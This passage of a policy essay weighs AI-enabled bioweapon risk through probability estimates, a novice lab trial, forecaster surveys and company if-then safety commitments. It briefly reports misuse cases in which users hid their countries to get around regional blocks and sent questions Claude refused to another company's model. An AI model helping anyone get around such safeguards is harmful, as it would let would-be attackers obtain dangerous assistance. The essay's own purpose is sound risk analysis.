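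Brent and McKelvey mainly recommend better tests of whether models can guide users through each part of the work. Such tests would be worth running even if the risk were a tenth as large, because they are fairly cheap and could help show how large the risk is. They also suggest that "broader interventions may still be needed", and an earlier version from June, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, conceded that it might already be too late for better tests to help much. Whether a broader intervention would be justified depends on the size of that "increased probability".

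### Scale as a reason to act

In its February report, Anthropic argues from both scale and likelihood. It acknowledges that past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been "rare with limited casualties", but adds that preliminary analysis suggests AI could make such attacks materially more likely, though this is very uncertain. Even so, it says "the potential scale of the damage is concerning enough to warrant taking action".

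That sentence fails the probability test on its own, because the potential damage is the same whether or not an attack is likely. But Anthropic then says that even a modest "but nontrivial" increase in risk should be a high priority, and that the consequences make "the expected harm substantial" even if few people attempt an attack. It cites *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, in which one scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. A tenth of that, 1,200, would still be a good reason for an AI company to take precautions.

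So the argument as a whole depends on likelihood. Its weak point is the word "nontrivial", which, like Gardiner's "realistic", sets a minimum probability without specifying a figure. Anthropic also gives chemical weapons a lower priority, partly because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and the authorities could notice the early ones. That distinction would not matter to someone who cared only about the worst conceivable outcome.

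The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, describes AI's real-world effect on weapons development as "unclear", partly because researchers can't legally test some of the dangerous steps. It also finds that rapid progress on benchmarks makes large-scale risks from near-future models "increasingly hard to rule out". This resembles the premise that nobody can exclude an attack, but "increasingly" implies that there is new evidence about what models can do. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong that evidence is, because much of it is confidential.

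Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* is the clearest recent argument from possibility. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought the White House a container with a dozen easily available ingredients that Claude had recommended for starting a pandemic. Hiebert treats this as proof that any internet user "can now conceivably" make a weapon of mass destruction. Having the ingredients doesn't show that anyone could make the weapon, let alone that every internet user could. The word "conceivably" keeps the claim from being false, but it also leaves the claim with almost no information about likelihood.

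Some warnings recommend measures whose value doesn't depend much on whether an attack happens. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls on the United States to invest in AI for, among other things, disease surveillance and diagnostics. Both would also help against natural outbreaks, which happen every year.

A tenfold cut in the likelihood of an attack would affect the recommendations differently:

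| Warning | Statement about likelihood | Main measure | If an attack were ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "A serious risk" | Classifiers, then targeted laws | Keep the classifiers, perhaps delay the laws |
| Brent and McKelvey | "An increased probability" | Better tests of models | Still run the tests |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI could "materially increase" it | Safeguards on capable models | Keep them if the increase is still "nontrivial" |
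| *International AI Safety Report* | "Increasingly hard to rule out" | None (it reviews evidence) | Nothing to change |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | AI is changing how threats arise | Disease surveillance and diagnostics | Still useful against natural disease |

### Bans without proof of intent

Anthropic has also had to make decisions about actual users, and its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes the five cases in which users hid their countries. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Another was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The others worked on relatives of the smallpox virus, venoms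 and toxins.

Research like that in the chikungunya case can lead to a vaccine or to a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Volz reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company chose to be cautious because overlooking a malicious user could do great harm.

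That reason alone would justify banning any biologist whose work could conceivably be misused, but Anthropic was more selective. It looked further into the chikungunya application partly because the research was supposed to take place at a military institute, which makes a weapons purpose more likely. It also banned the users because they had got around its regional blocks, which is against the rules whatever they intended.

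The restrictions on Anthropic's newer models are harder to justify, because they affect people who have broken no rules. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about current ones. It therefore restricted a wide range of biology questions on models such as Claude Fable 5 "out of an abundance of caution". Most people who ask such questions are probably doing ordinary science. Even in 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found that most of the roughly 35 research efforts were ordinary civilian work.

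Someone can act sensibly without knowing a user's intent if one mistake would be much worse than the other. Suppose that refusing a legitimate researcher wastes $1 million of work, and that helping a malicious user does $10 billion of expected harm. Refusing is worthwhile if the chance of malice is above 1 in 10,000. But this assumes that a refusal prevents all the harm. The people behind the chikungunya platform regained access within days and built a system that sent the questions Claude would refuse to another company's model. If a refusal prevents only 1 percent of the harm, the threshold rises to 1 in 100.

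Like the Graham-Talent forecast, Anthropic's claim became stronger when others restated it. Anthropic had said it took the cases as evidence of covert research with both peaceful and military uses, not as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

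### Speculative evidence and the cost of waiting

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research behind such warnings and finds it "nascent, often speculative in nature", or weak in its methods. One early study suggested that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it didn't compare them with the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, made that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. The paper also points out that information is only an early part of an attack, and calls for research on the whole chain of steps.

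Their review is partly out of date, because it covers models from 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic's later planning trial found that a model helped. Amodei thinks most skeptics have failed to appreciate how fast the technology improves. A study with 45 people could also easily miss a moderate effect. But their complaint about the rest of the chain still applies to Anthropic's trial, which graded written plans, and to the poliovirus conversations.

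Peppin and colleagues begin their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a good rule for judging the claim that an attack is inevitable, but it is less useful against a modest claim, such as that AI has raised the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Even that increase could justify a good deal of spending. Peppin and colleagues also say that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

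People who want to act now reply that waiting for final proof would mean waiting for a pandemic. Guerra wants defenses in place before AI-enabled weapons become "demonstrably effective", and Anthropic warns that there may be few early signs of an attack. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

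This is a convincing reason not to wait for evidence of harm, but few serious critics want to wait for it. Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to watch what scientists can actually do with AI in their laboratories, and thinks that regulators who start from worst-case scenarios will miss the difficulties real users face. Peppin and colleagues want controlled experiments. Both methods could produce evidence well before an attack. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for "clear triggers for action before a crisis", which would be one way to use that evidence.

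An attack could happen before even this evidence is available. Suppose better studies would take two years, the chance of an AI-assisted attack in that time is 1 in 1,000, and an attack would kill a million people. A safeguard that halves the chance would prevent 500 expected deaths, worth $5 billion at the invented city's $10 million per death. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the safeguard is worth $500 million. In either case, a company or government should adopt the safeguard at once if it costs $100 million a year, but should not adopt a halt to research that costs $100 billion a year. Whether to adopt a measure that costs $1 billion a year depends on which probability is right, and a warning that gives no probability doesn't help anyone decide.

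## AI-bio risk estimates with explicit probabilities

A few researchers have tried to estimate the risk as a probability. In July 2025, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question specifies an event, a size and a year, so it avoids the main faults of "not if but when" and of some older expert surveys.

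The institute then asked people to suppose that AI had reached a certain ability by early 2026, and to give the chance again. It tried 13 abilities. The median expert's answers included these:

| Situation | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live flu virus | 1.25% |
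| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

These answers seem somewhat inconsistent. The median risk estimate was higher for an AI model that does well on a test than for one that enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus, even though the first might not help anyone in a laboratory and the second would already have done so. The gap is small and could be noise, but some experts may have been reacting to the general idea of very capable AI instead of working out how each ability could lead to an epidemic.

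Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. It would probably be a mistake to take the survey literally and put the annual risk at 1.5 percent now. Experts who imagined AI passing the test by early 2026 were imagining unexpectedly fast progress, and may have assumed that AI would be surprisingly good at other things too. When the institute surveyed forecasters again after o3's result, their median estimate was still 0.3 percent.

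In the safeguards scenario, AI companies keep their best models' weights private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous answers. Large economies also require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, though this estimate is an opinion rather than a test result.

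### Six numbers multiplied together

A survey median doesn't show how anyone arrived at it. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti of the research organization GovAI builds an estimate step by step. The model covers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and releases it to start an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. It leaves out anthrax and attacks by governments. It multiplies six numbers:

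- A, the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try
- L, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- O, the share of those who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as DNA screening and the police
- R, the share of these capable people who would actually try in a given year
- E, the chance that a release turns into an epidemic
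- D, the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. In the table, an arrow shows how a figure changes in a scenario with much more helpful AI and no added safeguards. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
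| O | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Annual chance of an attack | 0.59% → 1.17% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |

The three groups add up to a 0.8 percent annual chance of an attack without the AI help and 5.6 percent with it. Righetti puts E at 20 percent, so the annual chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16 to 1.1 percent, close to the published figures of 0.15 and 1.05 percent. The published figures have very wide 90 percent intervals, 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI help and 0.15 to about 13 percent with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (interval 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (interval 1,200 to 305,000).

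In this scenario, a randomized trial finds that AI increases by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a flu virus within three months. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that if AI could also help discover new dangerous viruses, expected deaths would be about 52,000 a year.

The number of people who could carry out an attack rises about elevenfold in the main scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are graduates and others without biology doctorates, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try.

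Righetti also estimates that, among would-be attackers prepared to spend a month on the work, about a third would last three months and 8 percent would last a year. An AI model that helped only the most patient people would therefore add little risk. To make a large difference, it would have to help those who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

Righetti's scenario doubles R for everyone without a biology doctorate, assuming that more people will try something that has become easier. Without the doubling, the chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 percent, so nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motives rather than skill. The guess is reasonable, but laboratory experiments can't test it.

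### A mislabeled row and a missing 2,000 deaths

The summary tables in Righetti's report describe O as the share of people who "would still be caught" or stopped, but the body of the report shows that it is the share who get through. There, O is called a success rate, and 33,000 capable PhDs are multiplied by 65 percent to get the 22,000 who could succeed outside the laboratory. The label matters most in the AI scenario, where someone who read O as the share stopped would calculate that 74 percent of graduates get through instead of 26 percent. Their estimate of the chance of an epidemic with AI help would be 2.7 percent instead of 1.1, while the estimate without it would barely change, at 0.18 percent.

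The published figure for annual deaths is also puzzling. Righetti puts D at 2.5 million, and 0.16 percent of that is 4,000 deaths a year, which is twice as high.

The two figures differ because the model gives each input a range. The simulation draws 100,000 sets of values from those ranges, multiplies the values in each set, and reports the median result. The median of a lopsided range can be far below its average. If an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median is 1 million but the average is 3.7 million. Righetti's range for D also runs from 100,000 to 10 million. Its average is roughly 2.5 million, but its median is probably nearer 1 million, so multiplying by 2.5 million gives a higher answer than the simulated median.

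Adding the three groups together has the opposite effect. Their simulated medians for the annual chance of an attack are 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 percent, which add up to 0.5 percent. But the simulated median for all three together is 1 percent, because an unusually high draw for any one group is enough to make the total high.

The published 2,000 is therefore a median, although Righetti calls it "expected deaths". A planner who is unsure of the inputs and wants the expected loss should use the average of the simulated results. If those results follow a lognormal curve, which has a long right tail, the intervals imply an average of about 8,000 deaths a year without the AI help and nearly 60,000 with it. The wide intervals raise the averages above the headline figures, but also make them depend heavily on the most extreme guesses.

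### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. The median reviewer thought the AI scenario would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Taken separately, the six experts expected a smaller increase in deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000. They thought AI would enable about 350,000 people to make a virus and get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, about a third of Righetti's figure.

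Some reviewers wouldn't raise R at all because they considered it too speculative. Another saw no way for AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems. In several cases, one reviewer's whole 90 percent range for an input lay above another's.

The medians are still fairly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates, which probably pulled their answers closer. The draft also gave them reasons and evidence that a quick survey wouldn't have provided. One reviewer worried that multiplying so many guesses would "compound any errors in estimation". The results partly support this concern, since the median reviewer's range spans about a factor of 10 for the number of people, a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and a factor of 1,000 for deaths.

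### Eight weeks in the laboratory

L is the input that researchers can test most directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that model making a virus. They produced a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

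Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The trial doesn't show that AI made no difference, either. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The upper end is 17 percent, an increase of nearly 11 percentage points. That is about the increase in Righetti's scenario, so the trial can't quite exclude it, although the two differ in tasks,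 participants and time allowed.

There were also signs that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 69 percent kept human cells alive through several rounds of growth, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. In an analysis combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

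The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and many novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written instructions are a poor substitute for seeing the work done, though the unexpectedly high success rate with cells, even without AI, is some evidence against it.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the novices didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker might work for more than eight weeks and get more practice with the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

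### Forecasting the trial

The trial also gave forecasters something they could get wrong within months. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
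| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well. One trial is not enough reason to ignore the virologists.

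Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and another quarter said 1 percent or more. The estimates in the top quarter were at least 200 times those in the bottom quarter, a spread that the median does not show.

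Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them, and nine raised them.

That is a small change for people who had overestimated the AI group's success rate by a factor of five. It may be sensible, because an outbreak could also come from a skilled biologist, a government or an accident, and the trial provides little evidence about any of those. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so the closer agreement may not mean the estimates became more accurate.

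The median forecaster put the outbreak risk at 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Such a result would roughly double the estimated risk. A conditional forecast like this is more useful than a bare probability because it shows in advance how much a new result should change people's minds.

### Newer models

After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts may well be too low, because participants in the earlier survey expected AI to match the virologists on the troubleshooting test years later than it did.

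AI helps novices much more at a computer than at a laboratory bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. This is consistent with the laboratory result, since novices who get answers from a model must still do the physical work themselves.

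A trial from November 2026 has the same limitation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used the AI company's new model, Beam, with novices who used an existing model, Kimi K3. Both groups wrote plans for reconstructing a virus but did no laboratory work. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Its design measures what Beam would add to a world where attackers can already use Kimi K3. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to release Beam, but the result would look reassuring even if both models were dangerous. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

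### Guesses with decimal points

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about human extinction, but much of it applies here. A forecaster can base a probability on a record of similar events, a well-tested theory of how the event happens, or personal judgment. They argue that only judgment is available for extinction by AI, and that nobody can check how good that judgment is because the event is too rare. Expressing it as a number therefore gives a guess more authority than it deserves.

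The outbreak forecasts are hard to score. If 2028 passes without an epidemic of this kind, that will fit a forecast of 1.5 percent almost as well as one of 0.3 percent. Even if an epidemic occurs, the forecasts might still be hard to score, because people could dispute its cause, as they have with Covid-19.

The forecasts that can be checked give little reason for confidence either. Experts expected AI to pass the troubleshooting test much later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Because they underestimated AI in one case and overestimated it in the other, we can't correct the outbreak estimates simply by moving them all up or down. But the errors do give us reason to doubt that a high test score means a large increase in risk.

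Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, so it is also unclear how much of the 0.3 percent concerns terrorism. The figures Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for research accidents imply a worldwide chance of 0.008 to 0.4 percent a year, so accidents alone could account for nearly all of the 0.3 percent or almost none of it. Quoting the figure as the chance of a bioterrorist attack therefore overstates what the forecasters said.

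The estimates aren't independent. Righetti used answers from the July 2025 survey as evidence for several inputs, recruited some of its superforecasters as reviewers, and was an author of the laboratory trial. This isn't improper and probably improved the work, but the similarity between Righetti's 0.15 percent and the survey's 0.3 percent is weak evidence that either is right, especially since the two figures describe different events.

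### The case for writing the numbers down

The objection is weaker against risk estimates for biological attacks than against those for extinction by AI, because some of the inputs are based on records. Universities record how many degrees they award, and historians have estimated deaths in past epidemics. Righetti rates the evidence as high for A and D, medium for O, and low for L, R and E.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint applies fully to inputs like R, for which the evidence is very poor. Past attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggest that about 0.01 science graduates per million would try in a year. Attempts to kill American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million, if biological attacks are as common worldwide as those attempts are in the United States. Righetti settles on 0.03. Some experts and superforecasters in the survey gave answers as high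 as 100 per million, but Righetti suspects they misread the question.

Righetti replies that numbers can "highlight core premises where different experts disagree". Suppose a skeptic accepts the model but thinks AI would raise graduates' laboratory success from 1 percent to only 2 percent and change nothing else. The chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.16 percent to 0.19 percent, instead of to 1.1 percent. The skeptic and Righetti would know that they disagree mainly about how much AI helps, and that a larger trial with current models could narrow their disagreement. If they disagreed about R instead, such a trial wouldn't help, though governments might have secret information that would.

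This reply seems right, but it defends the model more than its final answer. Critics can dispute each of Righetti's inputs and recalculate the result. They can't do this with Brent and McKelvey's "increased probability", which has no size and so can't be wrong by a factor of ten. A survey median without reasons is also much less useful in this way, because it shows that experts disagree but not why.

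### If the estimates are ten times too high

Both the survey and the model pass the probability test. In the survey, the safeguards cut the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, the smallest number the question allows, the safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, worth $8.5 billion at the invented city's $10 million per death. If the probabilities were ten times smaller, the safeguards would be worth $850 million a year. Safeguards that cost $2 billion a year would therefore be worth buying at the survey's probabilities but not at the smaller ones.

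Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths a year at about $100 billion, enough to meet one AI company's definition of severe harm. A tenth of that amount would fall well short of the definition. Righetti says the risk "demands action, but not overreaction" and recommends targeted safeguards.

A tenfold error is quite possible here, since the top of Righetti's interval for the AI scenario is about 250 times the bottom. A planner can check a measure against both ends. A safeguard that prevented half of the expected deaths would be worth $6 billion a year at the bottom of the interval (1,200 deaths a year) and about $1.5 trillion a year at the top (305,000). If it cost $1 billion a year, it would be worth buying anywhere in the interval. Both calculations assume that AI can already do what the scenario describes. The 2025 trial found no sign of so large an effect, but its results don't show what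 today's models would do.

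## If-then commitments triggered by AI capabilities

A company that doesn't know what its next AI model will be able to do can still decide in advance how to respond. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes the usual form of such a commitment: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model until it does. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and he discloses in the paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic, the first company to publish such a policy.

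In his main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person until that person has a "substantial chance" of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. His notes suggest that this means a chance above 10 percent for someone who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A company with such a model may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching. It must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. If the company can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

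People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will gain a dangerous capability can accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year also expects the safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the commitment to require little more than some tests.

### Probabilities inside the promise

As written, the promise fails the probability test, because a model with capability X would need the same safeguards even if would-be attackers became ten times rarer. But whoever chooses X has to consider how common attackers are. Suppose that X gives each attempt a 10 percent chance of success. Ten attempts a year would then lead to one successful attack a year on average. At one attempt a century, there would be one success every thousand years, and expensive safeguards might not be worth their cost. Righetti models this step from capability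 to expected deaths. Karnofsky says that whether any commitment is wise depends on the specific risk, and his example assumes that the benefits exceed the costs.

The company must consider another probability when it decides how much evidence it needs. In the ideal experiment, ordinary, determined people would try to build a real weapon, some with the model and some without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies mostly use easier tasks. A model that fails an easy task would probably fail the real one too, but a model that passes might or might not be dangerous. As models improve, these tests therefore stop being reassuring well before they show that a model is dangerous. The company must then decide whether to act on a 1 in 100 chance that the model has capability X or only on a higher one, such as 1 in 2.

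Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out such a capability completely. If a policy required complete proof that a model lacked the capability, the "if" condition would be pointless because every model would trigger the safeguards.

The safeguards also leave some risk, and words such as "reliably" and "highly unlikely" don't quantify it. Stopping 99 of every 100 malicious users may be enough if there is one such user a decade, and far too little if there are a thousand a year.

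### Claude Opus 4 and "could not rule out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. Its policy at the time required these protections for models that could "significantly assist" people with basic technical backgrounds in getting, making or using CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 met that description. The company activated the protections because it "could not rule out the need" for them.

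One piece of evidence was the two-day planning trial described earlier. Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold, just short of Anthropic's threshold of 2.8-fold, though every plan had critical failures.

A result that close to the threshold is weak evidence of which side the true ratio is on. If trials of this kind commonly miss the true ratio by about 30 percent in either direction, the chance that it was above 2.8 would be roughly 1 in 3. There were also other warning signs. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers said that it performed differently from any model they had tested before.

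In practice, "ruling out" meant showing that a model was well below the threshold, which evidence can do. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 and kept it under the older ASL-2 protections because its improvements were modest and it did not approach the threshold. It did so even though nobody could have proved that Sonnet 4 would never help an attacker. Its standard therefore differed from the second premise of the argument from possibility, that nobody can exclude an attack, despite the similar wording. If Opus 4 had seemed ten times less likely to have crossed the threshold, Anthropic would probably have treated it like Sonnet 4, so the decision passes the probability test for the model's capability. It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have decided differently if attackers were ten times rarer.

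Anthropic's early use of the protections on Opus 4 is better described as inexpensive insurance than as worst-case reasoning. The new filters covered a narrow range of biological questions and added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. It wanted practice running them before a model clearly needed them, which was a reason to start early even if they proved unnecessary for Opus 4.

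Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its cost and on how likely it is to be needed. Suppose that the protections cost $50 million a year, including the time of legitimate researchers whose questions they block, and would prevent 60 expected deaths a year if Opus 4 had really crossed the threshold. At the invented city's $10 million per death, preventing those deaths is worth $600 million, so the protections would be justified if the chance that the model had crossed was above 1 in 12. A 1 in 3 chance would be enough, but at 1 in 30 the protections would be justified only if the practice they provided was worth the remaining $30 million. If the only available safeguard had been to withhold the model, at a cost of $5 billion, it would not have been justified even if the model had certainly crossed the threshold.

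Precautions of this kind are also hard to lift. Anthropic's later flagship models were more capable, so it was no easier to show that they were below the threshold. In February 2026 its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still under ASL-3.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer. As a precaution, the company treated the model as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

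OpenAI and Anthropic both released their products with extra safeguards, so neither case shows whether a company would keep an if-then commitment that required it to hold back a profitable model.

The companies' policies set their biological thresholds in different terms. Karnofsky quotes the OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions, and the Anthropic version is the one that applied to Opus 4:

| Policy | Whom the model would help | How much it would have to help |
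|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | A college-educated person without deep expertise | Enough for a "substantial chance" of success, perhaps over 10 percent |
| OpenAI, "High", 2023 | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | "Meaningfully improved assistance" that enables them to create a CBRN threat |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A non-expert | "Significantly", compared with other means |
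| Anthropic, 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly" |

Karnofsky's threshold depends on the attacker's chance of success, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much the model adds. A model that raised a novice's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would make success ten times as likely but leave it far below Karnofsky's 10 percent. A model that raised the chance from 1 to 9 percent would also fall short, though it would add hundreds of times as much danger as the first. A planner who wanted to limit expected deaths would multiply the added percentage points by the number of people likely to try.

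Unlike the other two, Google DeepMind in 2024 only listed possible safeguards and planned to choose among them case by case when a model reached a threshold. It said it would later match particular safeguards to particular thresholds. Until a company does that, outsiders can check whether it noticed the danger but not whether it kept its promise. However, Google DeepMind also planned early-warning tests to alert it before a model reached the threshold.

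### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's original policy was a promise not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. On February 24, 2026 it replaced that policy with one that no longer implies a pause. Karnofsky, by then working on the policy at Anthropic, led the rewrite, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.)

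The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. The old policy allowed for this in a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same capabilities. Karnofsky's 2024 paper also discussed such escape clauses.

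This argument is fairly strong for biological misuse, because an attacker needs only one helpful model. Suppose five companies sell equally helpful models, and the chance of an attack is 5 in 1,000 a year if any of the models is available and 1 in 1,000 if none is. If one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 5 in 1,000. Every company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to the risk, even though the five models together make an attack five times as likely.

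Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, is meant to keep companies from using this excuse. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and must say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on how little its models add to that risk, the company's board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

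The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| CB-2, new weapons | "Functionally substitute" for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detection and response |

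Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't say how large an increase would be significant.

CB-2 is the more precise of the two thresholds. It covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. It concerns a team that might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programs, but that without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Anthropic suggests comparing the team's position with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. A company that compared each model only with the previous one could miss a large increase in capability that built up in small steps.

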